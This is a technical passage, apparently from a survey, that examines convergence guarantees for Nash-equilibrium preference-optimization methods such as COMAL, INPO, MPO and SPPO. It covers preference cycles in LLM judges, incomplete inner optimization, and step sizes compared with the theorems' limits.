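The exact problem is hard to solve, so the algorithm works on an approximation with four players: the policy, its opponent, the preferences, and a penalty weight γ on moving the preferences away from the judge's. Ahmed and colleagues prove that, for a finite table of responses, the worst-case value of the average policy over T steps is within 1/√T + ργ_min of the best possible, up to constants, where γ_min is the smallest γ the algorithm allows. The theorem does not cover the policy at the final step.

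The theorem requires γ_min ≥ 1/(4β), so unless a further assumption holds, the error term left in its bound after long training is at least ρ/(4β). For ρ = 0.2 and β = 0.05, values from the paper's tabular experiment, this term is at least 1. The guarantee is then empty, because even the reference policy is within 1/2 of the best possible worst-case value. Its own worst-case value is at least 0, and no policy's can exceed 1/2 because the opponent can copy it.

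The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Ahmed and colleagues built 60 three-response games in which preferences cycle and one of the three margins is very small. They used a variant of the algorithm that the theorem does not cover. At ρ = 0.2, the robust policy ended 0.0014 below the best worst-case value, compared with about 0.032 for a baseline that treated the judge's preferences as correct. However, robust policies trained with ρ = 0.4 did worse than the baseline on average when the preferences moved only slightly.

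In a second experiment, they simulated three groups of annotators with different tastes and varied the groups' weights. The robust policy beat the baseline under at least 77% of the sampled weightings in every setting of their main comparison.

They also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, with PairRM as the training judge. This version uses sampled responses and keeps the final policy, so the theorem does not apply. Three language models not used in training compared the robust policy's summaries with those of a Nash-MD policy. The robust policy won 58% to 73% of comparisons in five of six configurations and 49% in the other. The comparison did not control for length, so length bias may account for some of the wins. The robust policy's summary is longer in each of the first three pairs that the paper prints, although three examples are weak evidence.

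### When the judge's game has no cycles

Many training runs use a judge that cannot produce a preference cycle. Under a Bradley-Terry reward model, let y⋆ be the response with the highest score, with no ties. For any other response y and any opponent y′,

σ(r(y⋆) − r(y′)) > σ(r(y) − r(y′)).

The top response y⋆ does better than any other response whatever the opponent plays, so it is a dominant strategy. Every mirror descent step raises the odds of y⋆ over every other response. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the win rate of y⋆ always exceeds the others' by at least 0.15. At η = 0.3, its odds against each of them grow at least tenfold every 52 steps. The final policy converges without a penalty, a trial step or a moving reference.

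The same conclusion holds for any finite set of responses that majority preference puts in a strict order, even if no response is dominant. The top response beats all the others and the bottom one loses to all the others, so the top one does better than the bottom one against any opponent. Mirror descent with any fixed step size therefore drives the bottom response's probability to zero. The next-lowest response is then effectively the bottom one, and the argument repeats until only the top response remains.

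COMAL's judge, an equal mixture of two Bradley-Terry models, also produces such an order. Let Δ₁ = r₁(a) − r₁(b) and Δ₂ = r₂(a) − r₂(b) be the score differences under the two models. The mixture prefers a to b when

½σ(Δ₁) + ½σ(Δ₂) > ½.

Since 1 − σ(Δ₂) = σ(−Δ₂), this is the same as σ(Δ₁) > σ(−Δ₂). The function σ is increasing, so the condition becomes Δ₁ > −Δ₂, or

r₁(a) + r₂(a) > r₁(b) + r₂(b).

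The mixture's majority preferences therefore follow the sum of the two scores and cannot cycle.

The top response need not be dominant. Suppose three responses have score pairs (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 0). The first has the highest sum but beats the second only 50.8% of the time. Against the third, the second wins 98% of the time and the first wins 75%. Mirror descent still converges to the first response, but slowly. Once the third response has negligible probability, the odds of the first over the second take about 1,000 steps to grow tenfold at η = 0.3.

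Liu and colleagues chose the equal mixture for COMAL's language-model experiments to simulate diverse annotators. But whenever one response to a prompt has the highest total score, the equilibrium puts all its probability on that response, so the full-support assumption in COMAL's theorem fails.

COMAL with exact steps would still converge in this game. By the identity behind the theorem, each step lowers the divergence from the equilibrium by at least m(1 − πₜ₊₁(y⋆))/β, where m is the top response's smallest winning margin. These reductions cannot add up to more than the starting divergence, so the probability of y⋆ must approach one. But plain mirror descent would also converge, and therefore so would iterative IPO with exact updates. Any advantage COMAL has over iterative IPO in these experiments must come from something other than cycles in the judge's preferences.

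Small changes to the judge, such as weighting its reward models unequally or adding a third with equal weight, can make its preferences cycle again. For example, three reward models with widely spaced scores could each reproduce the ranking of one of the three groups in the opening example of a preference cycle, and their combined preferences would then cycle too.

### How often measured preferences cycle

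Judges that compare responses directly, without scoring each one separately, can have preferences that cycle. If a judge decided every comparison by a fair coin flip, a quarter of triples would cycle on average, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. Position bias can also produce cycles. A judge that always picks the first response shown will prefer a to b, b to c and c to a if the pairs are shown as (a, b), (b, c) and (c, a).

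*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from three models at a time and averaged the verdicts over both orders of presentation. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested judges on long answers to questions. Ahmed and colleagues checked PairRM on 1,000 triples of summaries from their trained policies.

| Study | Judge | Share that violates transitivity |
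|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% of instructions |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21–23% of instructions |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |
| Ahmed and colleagues | PairRM | 1.4% of triples |
| Zarei and colleagues | Four judges | 0–1.7% of triples with consistent verdicts |

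The low rates from Zarei and colleagues cover only triples in which the judge picked the same winner in both presentation orders for all three pairs. Between 117 and 365 of the 800 triples met this condition, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Because this filter removes most cycles caused by position bias, the gap between these rates and the higher ones suggests that many cycles come from unstable verdicts. Xu and colleagues also attribute some of their cycles to position bias, and the rate they report for GPT-3.5-Turbo is close to what coin flips would produce.

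Better judges do not always have fewer cycles in their preferences. The literature summary in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) concludes that intransitivity is common and worse in weaker judges. But *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that writing out reasoning made pairwise judges more accurate and more intransitive.

Human votes depart from Bradley-Terry but contain few majority cycles. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds around any loop of models must sum to zero. Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, and found sums further from zero than sampling noise would explain.

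Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found a pattern in 1.8 million Arena votes that could produce such departures: when voters compared two versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times what Bradley-Terry scores predict. Suppose three models have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the top two are versions of one model. The log-odds around the loop then sum to 1.37 + 1 − 2 = 0.37 instead of zero, as Bradley-Terry implies, but the majority preferences still follow the scores, so they do not cycle. In the same data, statistical models that allow intransitive preferences predicted new votes almost no better than those that do not.

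*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports a majority cycle among three early models in Arena data. The cycle could be due to chance if few people compared those models. A model outside the cycle still beat all the others.

These votes compare whole models across many prompts, whereas a preference cycle in the game concerns responses to one prompt. Averaging over prompts can hide cycles. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models after averaging GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts, although the same judge's preferences did cycle on individual instructions.

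### Whether the remaining cycles matter

A large set of responses can be likely to contain a cycle even if few of its triples cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, if people's rankings are random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. As a rough example, suppose 1.4% of triples cycle, independently of one another. If 300 responses are divided into 100 separate triples, the chance that at least one of those triples cycles is 76%.

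A cycle among poor responses does not change the equilibrium if one response beats every other. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) calls such a response a Condorcet winner, a term from voting theory, and the equilibrium puts all its probability on it. Plain mirror descent also converges to this response if the step size η is smaller than m, the smallest margin by which it beats any other. When the other responses have total probability q, the pull toward the winner reduces the divergence from the equilibrium by at least ηmq per step, and the outward drift that causes circling adds back at most η²q.

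Only cycles among the best responses could keep a policy from settling. They may become more common during training, as the policy's responses grow closer in quality. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences cycled on 8.5% of instructions when Xu and colleagues had it judge responses from three models of similar strength, but on only 4.0% when the models clearly differed.

Cycles also do less harm when the contests are close. Suppose the best responses beat everything else and no margin among them exceeds m. Any policy that plays only those responses then has a duality gap of at most 2m, even if it never stops switching among them. In the PairRM measurements, the median absolute sum of log-odds around a triple was 0.96. If a cyclic triple had that sum and three equal margins, each winner would win 58% of the time, and always playing one response would leave a gap of 0.16. In the three-response game, always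 playing one response leaves a gap of 0.6 or 0.8.

Cycles with wide margins require strong and persistent disagreement, for example between groups with different priorities. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in a language model's pooled choices as mixtures of coherent rankings, so such disagreement can exist within a single judge. Evidence for such disagreement among people is weaker. *TASTE* (2026), a study of designers' preferences over AI-generated graphics, checked each of nine criteria for the high cycle rates that opposing factions would produce, but every rate was at or below the 21.1% expected by chance.

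Researchers who want clear cycles often have to construct them. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) did so with UltraFeedback, the dataset that supplied COMAL's prompts, by changing the criterion from one pair to the next. For example, a might beat b on honesty, b might beat c on helpfulness, and c might beat a on truthfulness. Developers of reward models may instead remove cycles. The pipeline for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects or gives less weight to labels that form cycles, then fits a Bradley-Terry model, which removes any that remain.

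## Unfinished inner optimization

Most of these algorithms define the next policy as the exact minimizer of a loss. But a training run takes only a few hundred gradient steps on that loss, usually without measuring how close the resulting policy is to the minimizer.

### The targets in the INPO loss

INPO's loss is the average over labelled pairs of

[h(y⁺, y⁻) − η/2]²,

where y⁺ is the winner and h is again the new policy's log-probability gap relative to the blend of the current and reference policies. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the pairs come from πₜ, the policy given by the regularized mirror descent step is the only one with the reference's support that minimizes the expected loss.

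For this policy,

h(y, y′) = η [P(y beats πₜ) − P(y′ beats πₜ)].

The published settings make both the target of η/2 for a labelled pair and these shifts very large.

| Run | η | β | Target for one labelled pair | Shift for a 0.1 difference in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMAL, Llama, rounds 1–6, and all Qwen2.5 rounds | 500 | 0.0007 | 250 nats | 50 nats |
| COMAL, Llama, rounds 7–18 | 10 | 0.033 | 5 nats | 1 nat |
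| INPO, main experiments | 200 | 0.0017 | 100 nats | 20 nats |

A shift of 50 nats multiplies the odds between two responses by 5 × 10²¹. With η = 500, the exact minimizer would therefore put almost all its probability on whichever response does best against the current policy.

Raising the winner's probability may not be enough to produce a gap of 250 nats. Suppose the winner has 300 tokens with a typical probability of 0.6 each. Its log-probability is about −153, so raising its probability to 1 would add only 153 nats. The rest would have to come from lowering the loser's probability.

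### How far training gets

Liu et al. and Zhang et al. report win rates and benchmark scores, but not the log-probability gaps or KL divergences that would show how close each round came to its minimizer.

The learning rate sets only a loose limit on the gap. With Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, one update changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. COMAL's main runs make about 312 updates per round, at an average rate of half the 5 × 10⁻⁷ peak, so a weight can move by about 8 × 10⁻⁵ in a round. Across the model's 8 billion weights, the gap could reach 250 nats if its derivative with respect to each weight averaged 0.0004 in size and every weight update moved the gap in the same direction.

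The effect of changing the target is more informative. Liu and colleagues also trained Llama with iterative IPO, which has the same target of η/2 but no fixed reference. At the start of a round, changing the target changes only the length of the gradient, which Adam largely ignores. Runs with targets of 250 and 5 nats should therefore behave alike until the gaps reach a noticeable share of 5 nats. The run with the 250-nat target deteriorated rapidly after six rounds, while the 5-nat run stayed stable. If Liu and colleagues used Adam or a similar optimizer, the gaps probably reached at least a few tenths of a nat, and perhaps several nats.

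The smaller experiments, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with up to three passes per round, suggest an upper limit. The final checkpoint of INPO with a target of 250 nats won only 52% of comparisons against the one with a target of 50. This would make sense if both targets were out of reach, though other explanations are possible.

A high win rate against the starting model does not show that training got close either. If a judge ranks all responses in one order, the best of nine samples beats a single sample 90% of the time, even though the KL divergence of best-of-nine sampling from the original policy is at most 1.3 nats.

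The value of the loss also doesn't show whether the inner optimization has finished, because noisy labels keep it high even at the minimum. Suppose a policy plays a and b equally often, and a beats b 60% of the time. With η = 500 and no penalty, the loss on pairs of a and b starts at 62,500 and falls only to 60,000 at the exact minimum. Logging h on new pairs would be more useful. With random pairs and labels, the average of h on winner-loser pairs should approach η times the average of 2(P(y beats y′) − 1/2)·[P(y beats πₜ) − P(y′ beats πₜ)], which we can estimate from a judge's probabilities.

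### How errors build up over rounds

Zhou and colleagues warn that the differences between computed and exact policies accumulate and affect the final convergence. How much they accumulate depends on the kind of error.

Suppose each round adds an error of typical size e to the log-probabilities. The regularized update keeps a fraction 1 − ηβ of the old error. With ηβ = 1/3, the value in both COMAL and INPO, an error that repeats every round adds up to at most 3e, and independent errors add up to about 1.3e. Without a penalty, after 18 rounds the repeated error would reach 18e and the independent errors about 4.2e. This calculation leaves out the game's response to the errors, which can amplify them when preferences cycle.

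Stopping early causes a less harmful error. INPO starts each inner optimization from πₜ. If πₜ is already the regularized equilibrium, it is also the minimizer, so the expected gradient is zero and the policy stays there however few steps the run takes. Away from the equilibrium, suppose training covers a fraction s of the distance from log πₜ to log πₜ₊₁ for every response. The result is

log π(y) = (1 − sηβ) log πₜ(y) + sηβ log π_ref(y) + sη P(y beats πₜ) + constant.

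This is an exact regularized step with the same β and a smaller step size, sη. Stopping early this way changes the path but not the equilibrium.

Real gradient descent does not move every response the same fraction of the way to its target. At the start of a round, the gradient of INPO's loss on a random pair is 2η times the estimate that self-play policy gradient (SPG) uses, so INPO with one plain gradient step per round is SPG, for a network as well as a table. INPO run to the minimum in each round is regularized mirror descent. With an intermediate number of steps, a table's common responses approach their targets first. A response with a probability of one in a million needs on the order of a million gradient steps, even though the loss is quadratic in the table's parameters. For a network, the loss need not be convex, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee of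 minimizing it.

### Theorems that allow approximate solutions

COMAL's Theorem 3 covers errors in the regularized games that the algorithm solves between changes of reference. If π̂ₜ₊₁ is the exact solution and πₜ₊₁ is the policy that training returns, the theorem requires

KL(π̂ₜ₊₁ ‖ πₜ₊₁) ≤ c₁²/(9t⁴), with c₁ = p·exp(−(D + 2)/p).

Here p is the smallest equilibrium probability, and D is the number of responses times log(1/q), where q is the smallest initial probability. The errors must shrink quickly enough for their total effect to stay finite. The theorem still assumes full support.

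In the three-response game, starting from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), c₁ is about 4 × 10⁻¹², so the first solution must be within about 10⁻²⁴ nats. D is a crude upper bound on the starting divergence, and replacing it with the actual value, 0.122, relaxes the tolerance to about 10⁻⁹. Even this is much stricter than necessary, because COMAL's simulation on the same game converged even though it removed only about three quarters of the divergence in each inner game near the equilibrium.

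Reaching the first tolerance of 10⁻²⁴ takes more than 5,000 exact steps at the rate the mirror descent theorem guarantees with β = 0.1. But COMAL's main language-model runs take six approximate steps before they change the reference. Nobody can check whether such a run has met the tolerance, because both the exact solution and p are unknown.

MPO moves its reference in the same way. In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) prove that each exact solution is strictly closer to the set of original equilibria than the last, unless the policy has already reached an equilibrium. Their inner algorithm approaches the exact solution at a linear rate but does not generally reach it in finitely many steps. Liu and colleagues criticize MPO's theory for requiring exact solutions, but Wang and colleagues state that their Theorem F.4 extends the analysis to approximate ones.

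Tiapkin and colleagues use a condition that researchers can partly check. In their proximal method, η is the outer step size and πₖ is the previous outer policy. For a candidate next policy π, define

R(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + (β/η) log[π(y)/πₖ(y)] − P(y beats π).

An exact outer step makes R(y) the same for every response. For an approximate step, take half the difference between the largest and smallest values of R, square it, and average over prompts. If this residual is at most ε in every round, then

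KL(π_β ‖ πₖ) ≤ (1 + η/2)^(−k) KL(π_β ‖ π₀) + 2ε/β².

With β = 0.01, the last term is 20,000ε. Reducing it to 0.1 nats requires ε ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁶, so the values of R for a prompt must typically lie within 0.0022 of their midpoint. If they vary by 0.05 either way, the term is 50 nats. The regularized equilibrium is never more than 1/(2β) = 50 nats from the reference policy, so the bound then guarantees nothing that wasn't already true of the untrained model.

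Errors that favour the same response in every round can leave the policy far from the equilibrium. Suppose two responses are equally good and the reference plays them equally often. If every outer step leaves R higher by 0.1 for the first response, the method settles where β times the log-odds is 0.1. At β = 0.01 the log-odds are 10, so the policy plays the first response 99.995% of the time instead of half the time. Its divergence from the equilibrium is 4.3 nats, which is large, though well below the floor of 50. Stopping early need not cause such persistent errors, because the residual can shrink as the outer policies approach the equilibrium.

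During training, one can compute R for sampled responses from estimated win rates and the log-probabilities of three models. The spread of R among the samples is a lower bound on its full spread, so a large value shows that the solution is poor, but a small value does not rule that out. Estimating a single win rate with a standard error of 0.0022 would take about 50,000 yes/no comparisons.

Tiapkin and colleagues also bound the residual by the squared gradient of the inner objective with respect to the weights, which can be estimated during training. But the constant in that bound depends on the parameterization and is unknown for a transformer. A small gradient could mean that training has solved the inner game or stalled on a flat part of the objective.

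### Single gradient steps and uniform sampling

EGPO avoids the inner minimization by making each theoretical update a single gradient step. The equivalence depends on how the method draws its pairs. Suppose both responses come independently from a distribution ρ, and the opponent is μ. In a table, the gradient of the IPO loss with respect to the parameter of response y is

4ρ(y) [r(y) − Σ_y′ ρ(y′) r(y′)], where r(y) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − P(y beats μ)/β.

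If ρ is uniform, the factor 4ρ(y) equals 4/|Y| for every response, and a gradient step of size ηβ|Y|/4 reproduces the tabular update apart from a constant that the softmax removes. If the pairs come from the current policy, ρ(y) is π(y), so each response's update is weighted by its probability.

The three-response game shows how much this changes the direction. The policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) is both the current policy and the reference. The table gives the change in log-odds per unit of η, with the same step size throughout.

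| Sampling | b over a | c over b |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.070 | 0.180 |
| In proportion to the square root of π | 0.037 | 0.185 |
| From the current policy | 0.006 | 0.186 |

With on-policy sampling, b gains almost nothing relative to a, although its win rate is 0.07 higher. Both have below-average win rates, but b is sampled more often, so its larger weight cancels most of its advantage. Dividing each pair's loss by its sampling probability would undo the weighting, but for long responses a few rare pairs would dominate the average.

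Zhou and colleagues note that uniform sampling is impractical for a language model because most strings are meaningless. They instead sample responses from the current model at a temperature of 2, choosing each token from the ten most likely. This temperature takes the square root of the odds between two tokens, so 9-to-1 odds become 3-to-1. The row for the square root of π in the table above roughly shows this effect for one token. Small differences multiply over the 64 tokens that their runs allow, so the distribution is still far from uniform.

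The optimizer also breaks the equivalence, which requires a plain gradient step. Zhou and colleagues trained their language models with AdamW, a variant of Adam that rescales the gradient separately for each weight. Even in a table with uniform sampling, Adam's first update would move every parameter by about the same amount, regardless of the differences in win rate.

A comparison of two language-model versions of Nash-MD is offered as evidence for the single-step approach. The version with the IPO loss and flattened sampling clearly outperformed the one that takes policy-gradient steps. But the policy-gradient version also sampled from all tokens at temperature 1, and it doesn't fully minimize its inner objective either. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of avoiding nested optimization from the effect of the sampling.

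### A slowly averaged target

Nash Prox keeps the inner optimization but does not divide it into separate problems. A literal version of the proximal method would copy the trained weights into the target network after a fixed number of steps. Nash Prox instead moves the target weights a fraction κ of the way toward the trained weights at each step, so about 1/κ gradient steps replace one proximal subproblem.

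For a tabular policy, averaging the parameters averages the log-probabilities, so the target is a geometric blend of past policies. This holds approximately for a network whose weights change little over the averaging period. Tiapkin and colleagues found that lowering κ during training helped. With their schedule of κ = 1/(0.3t + 1), the average age of the weights in the target grows with training, at about 23% of the steps taken so far, or 2,300 steps at step 10,000. Later subproblems therefore get more gradient steps.

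A slow target can stabilize the policy because it gives the policy time to respond to itself instead of to an out-of-date opponent. In a linear approximation of the three-response game with small mirror descent steps, β = 0.01 and a target penalty of 0.1, the target's deviation from equilibrium shrinks by about 55% every 1/κ steps if the target moves slowly enough for the policy to settle around it. If the target copied the policy after every step, the target penalty would have no effect on the next gradient, and only the penalty toward the reference would damp the rotation.

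The averaged version has no point where a subproblem ends and its residual can be tested, so the proximal theorem does not directly cover it, even in the tabular setting.

### Fixing the normalizing constant

SPPO fits each response's change in log-probability separately, so the constant Zₜ in the mirror descent step does not cancel. SPPO replaces log Zₜ with η/2, which makes the target change for each response η[P(y beats πₜ) − 1/2].

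Since log Zₜ is never below η/2, the approximation can only underestimate it, and the target probabilities generally sum to more than 1. In the three-response game with policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and η = 10, they sum to 1.62. A tabular policy cannot meet all three, and the one that minimizes the expected loss is about (0.06, 0.28, 0.65). The exact mirror descent step gives (0.04, 0.21, 0.75), so the error makes the step smaller, as stopping early does.

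The effect is different for a language model with long answers, because the sampled responses have a tiny share of the total probability. The network could meet all their targets by taking probability from responses outside the sample. A sampled response that wins half the time would then keep its probability, although the exact step would divide it by Zₜ/e^(η/2), which is 1.62 in the example. The odds among the sampled responses would still be correct, but those responses would gain too much relative to the rest.

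Other losses handle the constant differently. INPO and REBEL compare two responses, so the constant cancels. Direct Reward Optimization (DRO) trains a second function to estimate it. All three methods still rely on gradient descent to reach the minimum of their losses.

### Stopping early as a way to keep steps small

For the largest published step sizes, exact minimization could be worse than stopping early. With η = 500, β = 1/1500 and exact updates, a policy that starts from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) in the three-response game almost always plays c after one round, a after two and b after four. Stopping early reduces the effective step from η to sη, which could in principle make the policy spiral inward.

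However, the steps would have to be very small. Near the regularized equilibrium of this game, the linear approximation gives convergence only if sη is below about 0.031. Training could then move a labelled pair's gap by at most about 0.015 nats, although the target is 250 nats. With COMAL's later setting of η = 10 and β = 1/30, the limit is about 0.75 nats, or 15% of the 5-nat target. If gaps in real runs reach several nats, stopping early does not make the steps small enough for a game like this one. COMAL's judge produces no majority cycles, so its runs do not test the prediction.

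Stopping early also weakens the pull toward the reference policy. Suppose a run with η = 500 moves each gap by 5 nats instead of 250, so that s is 0.02. The penalty then removes 0.7% of the old log-probability deviation per round instead of one third. Over 18 rounds of INPO, it would remove about 11% of an initial deviation, compared with more than 99.9% under exact updates. The policy would still move toward the same regularized equilibrium, but the run would end long before the penalty had much effect.

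The value of s depends on the learning rate, the optimizer, the number of pairs and how similar the prompts are, and no one chooses it directly. Similarity matters because the prompts share weights, so training on one can also move others toward their targets. A prompt that resembles many others may move much further toward its target than an unusual one, so the effective step size can differ between prompts within a single run.

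## Few outer rounds and large steps

A last-iterate theorem describes the policy as the number of updates grows without limit. Published language-model runs stop after 3 to 42 outer rounds, and most of those with published settings use steps far larger than the contraction theorem allows.

### Rounds and settings in the main runs

The table lists the settings for three algorithms. MPO's η follows a slightly different convention, but in the notation used here it starts at about 0.8.

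| Run | Model | Outer rounds | Prompts per round | η | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Llama-3-8B | 3 | A new set each round | 200 | 0.0017 |
| MPO, safety | Gemma-2B | 3 | A third of the prompts | 1, falling to 0 | 0.2 |
| MPO, general ability | Llama-3-8B | 4 | 7,500 | 1, falling to 0 | 0.3 |
| COMAL | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 18 | About 10,000 | 500, then 10 | 0.00067, then 0.033 |
| COMAL | Qwen2.5-7B | 18 | About 10,000 | 500 | 0.00067 |
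| COMAL, small model | Qwen2-1.5B | 42 | About 10,000 | 500, then 100 | 0.00067, then 0.0033 |

Wu and colleagues trained SPPO for three rounds on 60,000 prompts in total, and the comparison of INPO with DENPO also stopped after three rounds. In the first version of Liu and colleagues' paper, posted in October 2024, the main language-model experiment ran for 42 rounds.

These counts overstate how often a run updates the policy for any one prompt. In the theorems, every update applies to the same game, and each prompt has its own game. Zhang and colleagues used new prompts in every round, so a tabular policy would have taken one mirror descent step per prompt in the whole run. In COMAL's runs, each prompt comes back every six rounds, so it gets three updates in 18 rounds and seven in 42. Rounds that don't include a prompt can change the policy for it only through the shared weights.

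In COMAL's theorem, a new step begins each time the reference policy changes. The 18-round runs therefore contain three steps. For the 42-round run, Liu and colleagues describe only one change of reference, after round 12, which makes two steps.

### Outer rounds and gradient steps

A COMAL round contains about 300 gradient steps, but all its responses and labels come from the policy at the start of the round. The opponent stays fixed throughout, so the round counts as one update of the game. Online methods such as Online IPO and EGPO sample from the current policy at every gradient step, so a run of a few thousand gradient steps contains a few thousand small updates.

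MPO falls between these cases. It samples new responses from the current policy for each update and takes four gradient steps on them. If an update uses one batch of 64 prompts, a round of 7,500 prompts contains about 117 updates. But the opponent's responses come from a frozen copy of the model, which also serves as the reference policy. Wang and colleagues replace this copy only at the end of a round, so they don't have to store another model.

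The frozen opponent changes what a round computes. MPO's theorem assumes that each round solves the regularized game, in which both players adapt. Against a frozen opponent πₜ, the exact solution is instead

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) exp(P(y beats πₜ)/β).

This is a plain mirror descent step with η = 1/β, which is 5 in the safety runs and 3.3 in the general-ability run. In a game with cycles, repeating this step moves the policy away from the equilibrium, even if each round's problem is solved exactly. The practical algorithm therefore lacks the convergence guarantee even in the tabular case.

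### Published steps and the contraction theorem

The contraction theorem for regularized mirror descent requires η ≤ β/(β² + 0.5) and guarantees that the KL divergence shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηβ/2 per round. Neither the INPO paper nor the COMAL paper compares its language-model settings with this condition. The last three columns below come from putting the published values into the formula.

| Setting | η used | Largest η allowed | Excess | Rounds to shrink the KL by a factor of e at the allowed step |
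|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMAL, first setting | 500 | 0.0013 | 375,000-fold | 2.25 million |
| INPO | 200 | 0.0033 | 60,000-fold | 360,000 |
| COMAL, small model, later setting | 100 | 0.0067 | 15,000-fold | 90,000 |
| COMAL, Llama, later setting | 10 | 0.067 | 150-fold | 900 |

At COMAL's speed of about five and a half hours per round, 2.25 million rounds would take some 1,400 years.

The excess is so large because both groups fix ηβ at 1/3. A larger step then requires a smaller β, which lowers the limit, so the excess grows as about 1.5η². With ηβ fixed at this value, a step satisfies the theorem only if η is at most 2/3, and therefore β is at least 1/2. Zhang and colleagues tried steps from 10 to 500 and Liu and colleagues tried steps from 10 to 1,000, so neither search included a setting the theorem covers.

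The condition is sufficient for convergence, but it isn't necessary. Suppose there are only two responses and a beats b 60% of the time. Whatever the current policy, a's win rate is 0.1 higher than b's. If ℓ is the log-odds of a over b, the exact update is

ℓₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηβ)ℓₜ + ηβ ℓ_ref + 0.1η.

Each round multiplies the distance from the regularized equilibrium by 1 − ηβ, so the update converges whenever ηβ is below 2. With η = 500 and ηβ = 1/3, 30% of the starting distance remains after three rounds and 0.07% after 18, even though the step is 375,000 times the theorem's limit.

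Cycles lower the limit on the step size η. Near the equilibrium of the three-response game, η must be below 2β/(β² + ω²), where ω ≈ 0.21. This bound is about 23 times what the theorem allows at either of COMAL's settings, but the nominal steps of 500 and 10 are still about 16,000 and 7 times too large.

Because the inner optimization stops early, the nominal η may also be a poor guide to the step that training takes. If a round moves the log-probability gap of a labelled pair by half a nat, it acts roughly like an exact step with η = 1. This η is still 750 times the theorem's limit for COMAL's first β and 15 times the limit for the later one. So the theorem almost certainly does not cover these runs, but they may converge anyway, especially when the judge's preferences have no cycles.

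### How many rounds it takes to see a cycle

The time that plain mirror descent needs to go once around the equilibrium follows from a linear approximation. Write the policy as π⋆ + δₜ, where δₜ is a small deviation, and let m(y, y′) = P(y beats y′) − 1/2 be the winning margin. In the three-response game, every margin against π⋆ is zero, so a response's win rate differs from 1/2 only because of δₜ. To first order, the mirror descent step becomes

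δₜ₊₁(y) = δₜ(y) + η π⋆(y) Σ_y′ m(y, y′) δₜ(y′).

The eigenvalues λ of the matrix with entries π⋆(y)m(y, y′) satisfy λ³ + ω²λ = 0, where

ω² = π⋆(a)π⋆(b)·0.4² + π⋆(b)π⋆(c)·0.4² + π⋆(a)π⋆(c)·0.3² = 5.28/121 ≈ 0.0436.

One eigenvalue is zero, and it belongs to a direction that would change the total probability, which no policy can do. The other two are ±iω with ω ≈ 0.209. Each update therefore multiplies the deviation by 1 + iηω, which turns it through an angle of arctan(ηω). For small steps the angle is about ηω, so a full turn takes

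2π/(ηω) ≈ 30/η updates.

| η | Turn per update | Updates per full turn | Growth of the deviation per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.6° | 100 | 1.2-fold |
| 1 | 12° | 31 | 1.9-fold |
| 3 | 32° | 11 | 6-fold |
| 10 | 64° | 5.6 | 110-fold |

Three updates with η = 1 cover a tenth of a turn. Over such a short arc, a policy that is circling looks much like one that is converging. Eighteen updates complete a turn only if η is at least about 1.7, and 42 updates only if it is at least 0.72. If MPO solved each round exactly in this game, the three-round and four-round runs would each cover about 139°, less than half a turn.

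While the steps are small, how far the policy turns depends on the sum of the step sizes, so more updates don't help if each is proportionally smaller. For example, 300 updates with η = 0.01 turn the policy as far as three with η = 1. A full turn in this game needs step sizes that add up to about 30.

Other games can't rotate much faster. The matrix with entries √(π⋆(y)π⋆(y′))·m(y, y′) is antisymmetric and has the same eigenvalues. Their squared magnitudes sum to at most 1/4, because no margin exceeds 1/2. The eigenvalues come in pairs ±iω, so ω is at most √(1/8) ≈ 0.35. Near an equilibrium that gives every response positive probability, a full turn therefore needs a total step of at least about 18.

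The linear approximation fails when steps are large. Under it, no update can turn the deviation by more than 90°, but at η = 10 the deviation more than doubles with each update, so the policy soon leaves the region where the approximation holds. With exact updates at COMAL's first setting, the policy jumps between single responses. From (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), it repeats the six-round sequence c, a, a, b, b, c, so an 18-round run would complete about three cycles. Without the penalty, the policy stays on each response for progressively longer: c for one round, a for two, b for three, then c for six and a for eight.

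In either case, a three-round run would produce c, a, a. The second policy beats the first 80% of the time and the third ties with the second, so someone who compared only successive checkpoints could conclude that training had settled on a. Comparing a with the starting policy would cast doubt on that, since a wins only 39% of the time. A fourth round would give stronger evidence, because it would produce b, which loses to the first round's policy 90% of the time. Even if every round jumped straight to the response that beats the last one, three rounds would produce each response only once, which is too few to show whether the policy ever returns to the first.

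### What the theorems guarantee at round three

A theorem about only the limit doesn't restrict the third policy. If someone replaced the first three policies of a convergent run with any others that have full support and restarted the algorithm from there, the theorem would still hold. COMAL's theorem also rules out moving away from the equilibrium if every solution is exact, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum amount of progress.

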